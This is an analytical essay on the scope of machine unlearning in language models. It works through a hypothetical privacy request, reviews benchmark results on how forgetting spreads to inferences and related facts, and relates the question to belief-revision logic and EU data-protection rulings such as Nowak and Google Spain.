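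The same distinction matters in *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from public databases of facts. Unlearning used only direct questions. The test added paraphrases, reversed questions and chains, which lead, for example, from a film to its director and then to the director's country. On a scale where 1 means that nothing of the correct answer remains, NPO on Llama-3-8B scored 0.64 for direct questions, 0.41 for chains and 0.21 for reversed questions.

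The paper's own method, NEDS, trains the model to keep about ten related facts for each one it forgets. It scored 1.00 on direct questions and on chains, and 0.73 on reversed questions. But the words of the forgotten answers still had an average probability of 0.79, down from 0.94, which looks more like suppression than removal. Some of the scores are also inflated by questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. A Mistral model scored 0.58 on the chains before any unlearning.

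Dahal and colleagues excluded from GONE's retention test any fact from which a search of up to three steps could reach the target. This gives a clean test of collateral damage, but it leaves out disputed cases like the night-shift roster. NEDS chooses which related facts to protect by their connection and similarity to the target, so some of them may well be premises for inferring it.

### What logic settles

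Logicians faced this problem long before language models existed. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied how to remove a proposition from a theory whose other propositions may imply it. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes to legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if the others still entail it.

Contraction, an operation in belief revision, uses the largest parts of a theory that do not imply the unwanted proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines the remainder set $K \bot p$, for a set $K$ and a proposition $p$, as the set of all subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$ but would imply it if any other element of $K$ were added.

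Removing a minimal deep unlearning set $U^*$ from $K$ leaves such a remainder. By definition, $K \setminus U^*$ does not imply the target. If one or more of the removed facts are put back, the facts still missing form a proper subset of $U^*$, so the target follows again because $U^*$ was minimal. By the same reasoning in reverse, the facts missing from any remainder form a minimal deep unlearning set.

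Logic therefore limits the options to the remainders but does not determine which to choose. In Camila's family, one remainder keeps the husband and the other keeps the father. Alchourrón and colleagues leave the choice to a selection function, which picks the remainders most worth keeping and retains only what they have in common. If it always picks one, the contraction loses as little as possible. If it picks them all, the contraction removes every fact missing from at least one remainder, which in Camila's family includes both premises. DUMIC's minimum cut resembles picking one remainder, and removing every supporting fact resembles picking them all. The table above shows how much damage the second approach can do in practice.

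The selection needs a criterion from outside logic. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a law of nature is kept over a single observation. DUMIC ranks facts by the model's confidence, which is easy to compute but probably reflects how often a fact appeared in training more than how much anyone needs it or whom it concerns. It therefore tends to remove the more obscure of two premises, even if that premise is about a bystander.

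In later work on belief bases, a base lists only the beliefs someone holds in their own right, and a belief derived from them is lost when the beliefs supporting it are removed. If the model's knowledge works like this, removing "the police investigated the whole night shift" also removes "the police investigated members of staff", unless the second is listed separately. An engineer who wants the model to keep the public account should therefore put the weaker statement in the retain set.

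### Whether a premise has to go

The case for extending a forget request to premises is short:

1. After forgetting, nobody should be able to obtain the fact from the model.
2. If the model keeps every premise of some route to the fact, a user can obtain it.
3. So the model must lose at least one premise of every route.

The conclusion follows, but step 1 is a strong requirement that does not apply to every request. Varga has reason to care whether people can infer the forgotten fact, but a publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel has no reason to care whether readers can infer the ending.

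Letting the model keep all the premises, with a filter to stop it from giving them together, is a weak answer to step 2 because a user can ask for the roster on Monday and about the police on Tuesday. A filter that tracked users across conversations might do better, but it would reduce their privacy.

A more serious difficulty is that premises are often facts about other people. If the model forgets who Wyatt's father is, Camila's request has erased a fact about Wyatt and Xavier, who made no request. The family rules allow a partial solution. They cannot produce a name that does not appear in their premises, so every derivation of a fact about Camila uses at least one premise that mentions her. Removing only facts that mention her is therefore always enough to block every derivation. This may mean removing more facts than the smallest sufficient set contains, and most of these facts also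 concern a relative. But it avoids erasing facts solely about other people, which neither choosing the smallest set nor relying on the model's confidence guarantees.

There may also be a great many premises. EDU-RELAT contains 700 facts about 100 invented people, and forgetting one relationship in it could require removing more than ten of them. A large model knows far more than that about real people, and every additional rule creates more chains of inference to the forgotten fact. Removing only a minimal set of facts helps, as the recovery of the Gemma model shows, but someone must first find the chains. DUMIC's search found at least one for 93% of targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen. For Gemma, however, it retained 1,376 chains, while a search of the full reference database retained 2,794. Blocking only half the known chains may not stop a user who happens on one of the others.

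This weakens the argument as a practical guide more than it refutes it. If blocking every route to the fact would mean removing a large part of the public record from the model, the requester's interest may not justify the loss, and the result should then be described as superficial unlearning. The argument still rules out keeping every premise and claiming that nobody can get the fact from the model.

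### When the user supplies a premise

The routes so far have relied on facts the model holds, but a user can also put facts in the prompt, including the forgotten one. If a journalist pastes in a newspaper story about Varga and asks for a summary, the model would only be repeating what the story says. Refusing would not keep that information from the journalist, who already has it.

Many methods nonetheless damage this ability. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, made two models forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then put the correct answer in the prompt with the question. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1. After RMU, the scores were 0.00 for a small Gemma model and 0.05 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. After NPO, they were 0.81 and 0.84. One prompt included the fact that an author grew up in Karachi, but the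 Gemma model altered by NPO answered Tokyo.

Their remedy adds a third term to the usual training objective. For each forgotten question $q$ with a supporting passage $c$, it penalises any difference between the altered model $p_w$ and the original model $p_{\text{orig}}$:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(q,c)\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot \mid q, c)\ \|\ p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

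$S$ is the set of such pairs, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With this term, every score for questions with the answer supplied rose to at least 0.95. NPO's forgetting became slightly weaker when the passage was absent, as the judge's score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but the loss seems small. The experiment also shows that "forget" and "keep" can apply to the same question, depending on whether the passage comes with it.

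Recovery, one of the original postulates in the logic of contraction, is disputed. It requires that if you give up a belief and later accept it again, you regain everything you lost along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. You read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any child. If a reliable source then tells you that she did have a child, you should not go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. An unlearned model should behave in the same way. If a user tells it that Camila's child is Wyatt, it may use that fact, but it should not start giving the name of Wyatt's father again. Contraction on a belief base avoids Recovery, which is another reason to prefer belief bases here.

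The case is harder when the user supplies one premise and the model supplies the other. For example, a model may have forgotten what the police did but still remember the night shift's roster. If a user writes that the police investigated the whole night shift and asks whether this included Varga, the model will say yes. The user could not have reached the answer without the model, so this is a real disclosure, unlike the newspaper summary.

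A workable scope has to consider only premises that users are likely to have already, such as what the newspapers printed. If the target had to stay hidden whatever the user added, the model could keep no facts at all. For example, if the model keeps the fact of where Varga studied, a user could add the premise "if she studied there, the police investigated her" and infer the target. A user could do the same with any other fact. Deciding which premises users are likely to have requires evidence about the public record, which the definition of deep unlearning leaves out.

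### Inferences that are only probable

Most of what people infer about one another is probable rather than certain, but deductive closure counts only valid inferences. Even the family rule is only usually right, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten who runs a company but retains the facts that a certain person oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts alone proves that this person is the chief executive, but together they make it very likely.

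Their definition replaces "follows from" with a score. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the facts that the model still holds after unlearning, each with the model's confidence in it, and let $f(\mathcal{G}, e)$ measure how strongly a judge can infer the target $e$ from them. Forgetting succeeds if

$$f(\mathcal{G}, e) \le \gamma$$

for a chosen threshold $\gamma$. In practice they take only the part of $\mathcal{G}$ near the target and use a strong language model as the judge, after checking it against human experts. They found that even facts the model held with low confidence could do much to give a target away.

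This is more realistic than a list of rules, but it makes the scope also depend on the choice of threshold, which has no natural value, and the choice of judge. A more capable judge infers more from the same facts, so an unchanged model could pass this year and fail next year under a better judge.

A probabilistic standard also risks covering general knowledge. In their textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a well-known case in which a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes then concludes that he is at higher risk and raises his premium, although he took no part in the study. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have supported the same conclusion whether or not he had taken part.

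Suppose a smoker asks a model to forget that he is at high risk of cancer. The model can infer this from two facts: he smokes, and smoking causes cancer. Logically, removing either would block the inference, but only the first depends on information about him, and forgetting the second would take useful medical knowledge from everyone. This suggests that a model should keep any fact it would have learned just as well without data about the requester. By this test, it would also keep the fact that police usually question staff after an accident, even though this lets anyone guess that they questioned a laboratory's chemists after an accident there. Whether the law treats an inference about someone as that person's data is a separate question.

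The test does not justify keeping the clues about the chief executive, because each is a fact about that person. The model would have to forget enough of them to make the inference weak, and reasonable people will disagree about how weak it must be.

### The night-shift question

To apply this to Q3, one can list the routes to the fact that the police investigated Varga. Belief-base logic has a name for a smallest set of facts that implies the target: a kernel. To forget the target, the model must lose at least one fact from each kernel, and here there are three:

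- The fact itself.
- The police cleared Varga. (They clear only people they have investigated.)
- Varga worked the night shift, and the police investigated the whole night shift.

The first two kernels contain one fact each, so the model must forget both. Varga might regret losing the second, which is favourable to her, but the model cannot keep it without revealing the investigation. With the third kernel, as with Camila's family, there is a choice. The model can forget either that Varga worked that night or that the police investigated the entire shift.

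The label for Q3 therefore depends on what else the model still knows. If the model has forgotten that the police investigated the whole shift, it can safely give the full roster. Otherwise, it must leave Varga out. A scope can still assign one label per question, but it cannot assign the labels independently, and a test that scores each question separately will miss a model that keeps both the full roster and the fact about the investigation.

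It seems better to remove Varga from the roster. Her shift is a fact about her, whereas the police inquiry concerns the whole staff and is part of the public history of the accident. Newspapers probably reported the inquiry, so many users could supply that premise themselves, while few have the roster. With Varga removed, the model could answer Q3 with her colleagues' names, as long as it doesn't present the list as complete. Of the names in the full answer, only hers would be in scope.

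This solution has two weak points. If the model also knows all the laboratory's staff and who worked the day shift, a user can find the missing name by elimination. NPO suppressed this form of reasoning among the least in the tests by Qian and colleagues. Those lists add another kernel, so the model would have to forget something in it as well. If Varga were publicly known as the chemist who raised the alarm that night, her presence would be part of the accident's history. It would then make more sense to keep the whole roster and have the model say only that the police investigated members of staff.

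## Events, people and words connected with the target

Q3 matters to Varga because its answer helps reveal that the police investigated her. Q4, Q5, Q6 and Q8 are more loosely connected to that fact, through a shared person, accident, toxic agent and name. A model can usually answer all four without revealing the investigation, but unlearning often damages its answers to questions like these.

### Four kinds of connection

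These questions are all related to the target, but the relations differ in ways that affect the label. They can be separated by removing whatever states the target from a full, correct answer and looking at what remains.

| Relation to the target | What remains of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About it | Nothing | Q1 |
| Mentions it | A shorter answer that is still correct | Q5, answered at length |
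| Shares a person, event or thing with it | The whole answer | Q4, Q6 |
| Resembles it only in wording | The whole answer, which concerns something else entirely | Q8 |

Q6 is connected to the target only indirectly, because the investigation concerned the release and the release involved the agent. Q8 shares only a name with the target. A question can also have the same form as Q1 but a different subject, such as whether the police investigated a banker for fraud.

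Q5 can fall in two rows, depending on the length of the answer. The one-sentence answer "A toxic agent escaped from a laboratory" contains nothing to strike out. A three-page answer would probably cover the police inquiry and might name Varga.

The rows also shift with the target: Q4 would be about it if Varga had asked the model to forget her entirely.

### When public context can stay

Public context is normally out of scope because answering reveals nothing that the request covers, while refusing keeps useful information from other people. A doctor may need the answer to Q6, and the people of Harlow Bay have at least as much claim to the history in Q5 as Varga has. The model would also have learned nearly all of this without any data about her. If a long answer mentions the target, the model can leave out that passage and give the rest.

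This remedy fails when the passage is essential to the account. Suppose Harlow Bay had led to a single famous trial, with Varga as the defendant. Any correct answer to "How did the case end?" would have to include her. Calling her "a chemist" wouldn't hide her from readers who could look up the defendant, and leaving out the trial would misrepresent what happened.

Some real events cannot be fully explained without mentioning a particular person. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) ranked Wikipedia articles by their closeness to various topics. For the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, the second-closest article was about Bruce Edwards Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI held responsible. A model that forgot him could not explain how the investigation ended. In such cases, the kind of connection does not determine whether the model should still answer a question, and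 someone has to weigh the person's interest against the public's.

Varga's own case is easier, because the history of the accident loses very little without her name.

### The ripple effect as a curve

Rinberg and colleagues built their ranking to measure how far the effects of unlearning spread. Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the altered one, and $U(\theta, c)$ the model's score on questions about a concept $c$. The knowledge-delta is the score that the model loses on that concept:

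$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

A semantic distance $d(c,c')$ is any non-negative number that expresses how far apart two concepts are. It need not be the same in both directions. The ripple effect of unlearning $c$ is then the average loss among concepts $c'$ at each distance $x$, drawn from a body of knowledge $\mathcal{K}$:

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \mathcal{K}\,\mid\, d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\big]$$

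This gives a curve instead of a single score for everything outside the forget set.

They started with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, and used a language model to reduce these to 584 seed topics. For each topic they retrieved the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles and had the model write five questions per article, which produced 352,961 different questions. They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released.

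All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered with distance. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, left accuracy low at every distance. Even the better methods caused some loss of accuracy on remote topics, although earlier tests of the same methods had found minimal loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

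Rinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, got nearly identical curves, and concluded that the curve depends far more on the method than on the model. Their evidence covers only two methods, since they ran ELM on all three models and RMU only on Zephyr. The results also depended on when unlearning stopped, because RMU's accuracy fell steadily as unlearning went on, while ELM's fell sharply and then partly recovered.

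The other main finding is that, although accuracy fell most near the target, the closest neighbours were suppressed much less than the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. That would fit the failures on paraphrases described earlier. But the neighbouring questions come from an encyclopaedia, while WMDP tests specialised knowledge with hazardous uses, so a method that removed only the hazardous part of a subject would produce the same gap.

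The drops may also understate the damage. The correct option was C in 44% of the generated questions, so a model that knew none of the answers and always chose C would still score 44%.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest only that, when the target is a whole concept, the loss should be large near the target and small far away. They do not specify the curve's shape in between. Varga would want a large loss at her one fact and none elsewhere, while a government worried about weapons might accept a loss that shrinks gradually with distance.

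Even an agreed curve would not define a scope, because it averages over everything at a given distance. In their ranking, the closest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of that name, and "Blood orange" comes sixth. Such a distance could easily put the violinist in Q8 closer to Varga's request than the night-shift roster, although only the roster helps to reveal the investigation.

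### Which neighbours lose most

Closeness of subject may not be the best predictor of damage. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten prominent people, then tested three groups of questions about other subjects. The first group was about people in the same professions, and the second was about people whose Wikipedia pages linked to and from those of the forgotten ten. The third had the same sentence form as the forget questions. To build this group, they masked names and dates and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another, so that all questions of the form "When was X born?" matched.

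The table gives the percentage fall in answer quality, calculated from their scores, each an average of four measures. DPO trains the model to prefer refusing over giving the original answer.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

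Every method did the most harm to questions of the same form as the forgotten ones. Wording can't fully explain this, because the gap remained when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions. Under gradient ascent, the same-form group then lost 56%, while a group with different forms lost 49%. Questions of one form usually ask for one kind of fact, such as a date of birth, and unlearning may disturb how the model handles that kind of fact.

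Their results for the invented authors in TOFU are less clear. They write that same-form questions had the largest loss there too, but their printed scores show a larger loss for the same-profession group under three methods and a tie under NPO.

In the tests by Peleg and colleagues described earlier, facts about the same shuttle were instead at greatest risk. After RMU with the simpler training data, the model could state none of them, but its accuracy on same-form questions fell only from 36% to 34%. The two results are compatible because Chang and Lee wanted whole people forgotten, so other facts about the same person were targets, not neighbours. For Varga, whose request names one fact, Q4 is probably at greater risk than the question about the banker.

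Chen, Wang and colleagues (*PrivUn*, 2026) studied how forgetting spreads between private records. They trained a small Llama model on Enron emails and some news, then made it forget 20% of the personal details in the emails. Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail for 14.5% of all questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it did so for 0.49% of the details it was meant to forget and 0.43% of the others. Forgetting had spread completely, whereas Kim and colleagues had found little spread even between facts about the same author.

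The spread was welcome here because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to forget all the private details. It was also shallow, since after further training on only 50 examples the model gave more than half of the details in both groups.

To find out how the forgetting spread, they correlated how much the model forgot each unlisted detail with its closeness to the listed ones, measured in three ways. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had almost no correlation with forgetting ($r = -0.05$), and similarity between the model's internal representations had a weak one ($r = 0.36$ at best). Gradient similarity, which measures whether training on two records changes the parameters in the same direction, had a much stronger correlation, with $r = 0.73$ for gradient ascent and $0.55$ for NPO.

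The success of gradient similarity is less surprising than it looks. A small step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the average gradient on the forget set and $\eta$ the step size. The loss on any other record $x$ then changes by

$$L(x;\theta + \eta g) - L(x;\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\, \nabla L(x;\theta)\cdot g$$

The left side is how far the model has forgotten $x$, and the right side is the gradient similarity multiplied by the step size. A strong correlation is therefore close to what calculus predicts, though calculus does not guarantee that it would last over many steps. The failure of the email network is more informative because it means an engineer cannot find the affected records by looking up a person's contacts. That failure is not evidence about the night-shift roster, since Chen and colleagues did not test facts that imply one another.

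All their questions also followed one template, "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]". If sentence form matters as much as Chang and Lee think, the template alone could explain why forgetting spread so evenly. It might also explain the weak result for internal representations, which may have differed too little between such uniform records. With more varied facts, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and Dahal and colleagues both found that retained facts were damaged more when their representations were closer to the forget set.

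Changes inside the model can reveal harm to neighbouring topics that tests on general text miss. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how strongly the loss on a text responds to each parameter, before and after unlearning. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP as the target, this sensitivity changed by 7.1% for the target texts, 6.0% for texts from the same field whose content the model should retain, and 0.2% for general text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose about ten-thousandfold on the target texts and a hundredfold on the neighbouring ones. It did not change on general text, so an evaluator who measured perplexity only there would have found no harm.

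### Harmless questions next to forbidden ones

A prompt often contains several questions, or a question with some background. If someone asks Q1 and Q6 together, the model should refuse to say whether the police investigated Varga but still explain how doctors treat exposure to the agent. Current methods often fail at this, even when the model handles each question well separately.

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) moved ordinary MMLU questions closer to the forgotten subject without changing the correct answers. They inserted hazardous material into a question, placed a whole WMDP question before it, or added a harmless or hazardous version of a short cue. The table shows some of their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent, where guessing would score about 25.

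| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU alone | MMLU with inserted material | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

RMU seemed to do almost no harm on plain MMLU, but putting one hazardous question first brought the model's accuracy close to chance. A short hazardous cue did less damage, with accuracy at 50.2% compared with 53.1% for the original model. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

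Ling and colleagues' method, RA², pulls the model's activations on forget texts towards the nearest activations from retained text, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. When they reversed the pull and changed nothing else, the model forgot just as well and kept its MMLU score, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43% to 24%. Accuracy on neighbouring questions therefore seems to depend on where the activations end up as well as how far they move.

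Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one forget question and one retain question in the same prompt, in both orders. Let $\text{RIS}$ be the average score on the retain questions and $\text{FIS}$ the average on the forget questions. Their measure is

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\, 0)$$

On SEPS, a model scores 1 if it answers every retain question and no forget question, and 0 if it refuses everything. Among ten methods tested on TOFU, the best score was 0.28 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors and 0.15 when it had to forget 5%. One method scored 0.72 for retention and 0.97 for forgetting on separate questions, but only 0.04 on SEPS.

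The failures depended on how the model had learned to forget. Models trained only to avoid the old answer treated a whole prompt as forbidden if it contained a single forget question. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to answer whichever question came first and refuse the next, even when the first was the forbidden one. Their training had included only single questions. When Jeung and colleagues trained on mixed prompts instead, the score rose to 0.55, so the training examples caused much of the problem.

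In their benchmark BLUR, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) combined questions in a similar way for three other forget sets. They measured how much the model's answer to a retain question after unlearning overlapped with the original model's answer. Adding a forget question to the prompt more than halved this overlap for all five methods on all three sets. For gradient ascent on WMDP, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once, which can't be ruled out because Hu and colleagues give no figure for the original model on the combined prompts. The comparison by Ling and colleagues avoids this problem.

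BLUR also includes a subtler test, which replaces a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term common in the forget texts. An algebra question might then have "Mpro", a viral enzyme, among its numerical answers. This cut the RMU model's accuracy from 61% to 50% but hardly affected most other methods. If the answer to a question reveals nothing about the target, the model should still give it, even when a forbidden word or question appears alongside.

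### A chain of small steps

All these tests assume that someone has already sorted the questions into those to forget and those to keep. A chain of similar questions shows why the sorting is hard:

- **A.** Did the police investigate Varga over the release?
- **B.** Did the police question Varga about the release?
- **C.** Did any official question Varga about the release?
- **D.** Did Varga give evidence to the public inquiry into the release?
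- **E.** What was Varga doing at the laboratory that night?
- **F.** What was Varga's job at the laboratory?
- **G.** Where did Varga train as a chemist?
- **H.** Which universities train chemists?

The chain supports an argument that every request has a sharp edge:

1. The request covers A.
2. It does not cover H.
3. It either covers or does not cover each question in between.
4. So somewhere in the chain, the request covers one question and not the next.

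The argument is valid because some question in the chain must be the first that the request does not cover, and the request covers the question just before it. Premise 1 is safe because A is the request itself. Premise 2 is safe because a request that covered H could cover almost anything through a slightly longer chain.

Premise 3 is open to doubt. Its main support is that the model must either answer a question or not. The model's behaviour therefore has a boundary, but Varga's request may not determine where it lies. She may never have thought about C or D, and two careful readers could label them differently without either misreading her.

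Some difference as small as the one between C and D must matter, at least for what the model does. If a difference that small could never change the label, A would have the same label as B, B the same as C, and so on to H.

For a single fact, one can often find that difference by asking what an answer would reveal. E may place Varga on the night shift and so, like Q3, help to reveal the investigation. F and G do not help to reveal it. Only B, C and D remain doubtful, because they make an investigation more likely without establishing it.

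A topic has no natural boundary separating it from related subjects. Rinberg and colleagues rank the neighbours of influenza B virus from influenza A through avian influenza, rhinoviruses, herd immunity and DNA sequencing to a piece of database software. Xu and colleagues observe that earlier work on forgetting whole domains left the scope implicit. Their definition covers knowledge "tied to a coherent semantic domain", but doesn't specify how close the tie must be.

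### A cut-off, a score or a band

Whoever runs the model can set a cut-off. Its exact place is arbitrary, but everyone can know it in advance and check whether the model keeps to it. A cut-off by distance is a poor choice. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the 400th article in the ranking for influenza may still be closely related, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be only loosely related. It seems better to define the cut-off by a kind of fact, such as any contact between Varga and the authorities over the release. The cut-off would then fall between D and E, unless E reveals the investigation.

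Another reply gives each question a score $w$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the request covers it. This respects the gradual change along the chain, but the model still has to act. Suppose that answering a fully covered question does harm $a$ and refusing a fully uncovered one does harm $b$. Answering then costs $wa$ and refusing costs $(1-w)b$, so the model should refuse when

$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

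The score still needs a cut-off, and where to put it depends on how one compares the two harms. One advantage of the score is that a small error near the cut-off does little harm, because answering and refusing are about equally harmful there.

The "undecided" label instead covers a band of questions in the middle. The chain argument also applies to this band, at both of its edges. Those edges matter less, because moving a question from "forget" to "undecided" only removes it from the score. The danger is that an evaluator can hide a model's failures by labelling the awkward questions "undecided".

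Reporting results for every reasonable cut-off within the band prevents this. Suppose reasonable readers agree that a model should refuse questions A to C and answer F to H, but disagree about D and E. A model that refuses A to E and answers the rest makes no errors if D and E are left out. If the cut-off falls after C, the model wrongly refuses two of the five questions it should answer, an over-forgetting rate of 40%. The rate is 25% if the cut-off falls after D and zero if it falls after E. A range of 0 to 40% describes this model more accurately than any one of those figures.

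A band reported in this way seems better for judging a model than a single cut-off or a score. But it does not settle how a deployed model should respond to a boundary case such as the question about Botox for migraines, which Hu and colleagues also call ambiguous.

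## What privacy law requires to be erased

If Varga lives in the European Union, data protection law gives her a right to have certain information about her erased, and a company that refuses needs a legal reason. Legislators wrote these rules with databases in mind, and judges have since applied them to search engines and exam papers. To do so, the judges had to decide how much a request covers beyond its wording, and in their rulings they gave reasons for decisions that engineers often make just by choosing examples.

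### Information relating to a person

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, protects personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could work out who she is by means they are reasonably likely to use, such as combining two sources. A description of Varga can therefore be her personal data even if it leaves out her name. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

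In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained the phrase "relating to". Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute withheld his exam script, and the Irish regulator agreed that the script was not personal data. The CJEU disagreed, holding that "personal data" covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, whether or not they are private, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's script was linked to him in all three ways: it showed what he knew, the institute had collected it to evaluate him, and the result could affect his career.

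The examiner's comments on Nowak's exam script were also his personal data. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, quotes the Court as adding that this holds even though the comments also relate to the examiner. So one record can be about several people. For example, "The police investigated the whole night shift" relates to everyone on that shift, so erasing it for Varga would also erase information about colleagues who may want it kept.

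General knowledge falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Nowak*, the CJEU contrasted an exam, which measures one individual, with a representative survey, which seeks information independent of any individual. Likewise, in the earlier example of the smoker, "smoking causes cancer" is not personal data, but "this man is at high risk of cancer" is, even if someone only inferred it.

This definition of personal data is much too wide to set the scope of Varga's request, because it covers where she studied as well as the investigation. The conditions on the right to erasure narrow the scope.

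### The grounds and exceptions in Article 17

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller must erase personal data without undue delay if the person asks and at least one of six grounds applies:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds. An objection to direct marketing always suffices.
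- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Article 17(3) then removes the right to the extent that processing is necessary for one of five purposes:

- exercising the right of freedom of expression and information;
- meeting a legal obligation, or carrying out a public task or official authority;
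- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it;
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

National law can further restrict the right to erasure. Section 60 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 does so, according to guidance from the country's Data Protection Commission.

Varga never consented, so she would probably object or argue that the developer no longer needs the data. The ground she chooses could affect how much the developer has to erase. An objection can be limited to the investigation, whereas a finding that the developer unlawfully copied a whole file on her would cover everything in the file.

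The words "to the extent that" also let a controller keep a fact for one use and not another. A company that Varga is suing may keep her file for its lawyers without letting a chatbot reveal it to strangers. Separating uses this way is easy in a database but hard in a model, where the same parameters are used for every purpose.

Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links, copies and replications erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

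### Searches on a name

The best-known ruling on erasure was made under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name led to announcements in a newspaper's online archive about a property auction to recover his social security debts. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), when the announcements were 16 years old, the CJEU held that he could have the links removed from the results for his name, unless the Spanish court found a particular public interest in them. The newspaper's pages could stay online. He did not have to show that the results had harmed him.

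The obligation is to leave a particular result out of a particular search. The Court tied it to searches on a person's name because such a search gathers scattered information into a profile that would otherwise be impossible or very difficult to assemble. The same page may still appear in other searches. Results for "Elena Varga" would leave out the newspaper story, but results for "Harlow Bay accident" could include it.

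This gives a clear boundary, but it fits chatbots badly. In Q2, the user asks which chemist the police questioned, so Varga's name appears only in the answer. A model would satisfy a literal copy of the *Google Spain* rule if it withheld the investigation from every prompt containing her name, even if it named her in reply to Q2. The RMU model that broke down at the word "Challenger" but still answered reversed questions behaved much like this.

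There are two reasons not to apply the search-engine rule literally to a language model. Someone who searches for the accident gets a list of documents to read, while a chatbot supplies the name at once. Also, Google could leave the newspaper's page in place because someone else had published it and was responsible for it. Article 17 of the GDPR requires the controller to erase data, and it does not mention queries.

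Google also refuses many delisting requests. *What Should LLMs Forget* cites figures showing that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, 84% of them from private individuals. Nearly half concern categories such as professional information or wrongdoing, where Google approves between 3.4% and 34.4%. For more sensitive categories, including crime and home addresses, it approves between 48.2% and 96.8%. Varga's case touches on her profession, alleged wrongdoing and crime, so her chances could depend heavily on how the reviewer classifies it.

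### Messages with an equivalent meaning

Another branch of law deals directly with rewording. In 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and added a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory. She went to court after Facebook did not delete the post at her request. The case reached the CJEU, which had to decide whether a court may order a platform to remove other posts with the same meaning.

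In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court held that EU law allows such orders for both identical and "equivalent" content. It reasoned that a defamatory post is illegal because of the message it conveys, whatever words it uses. If an order covered only the original wording, anyone could get round it with a small change, and the victim would have to sue again each time. The same argument supports treating a paraphrase of Q1 as in scope.

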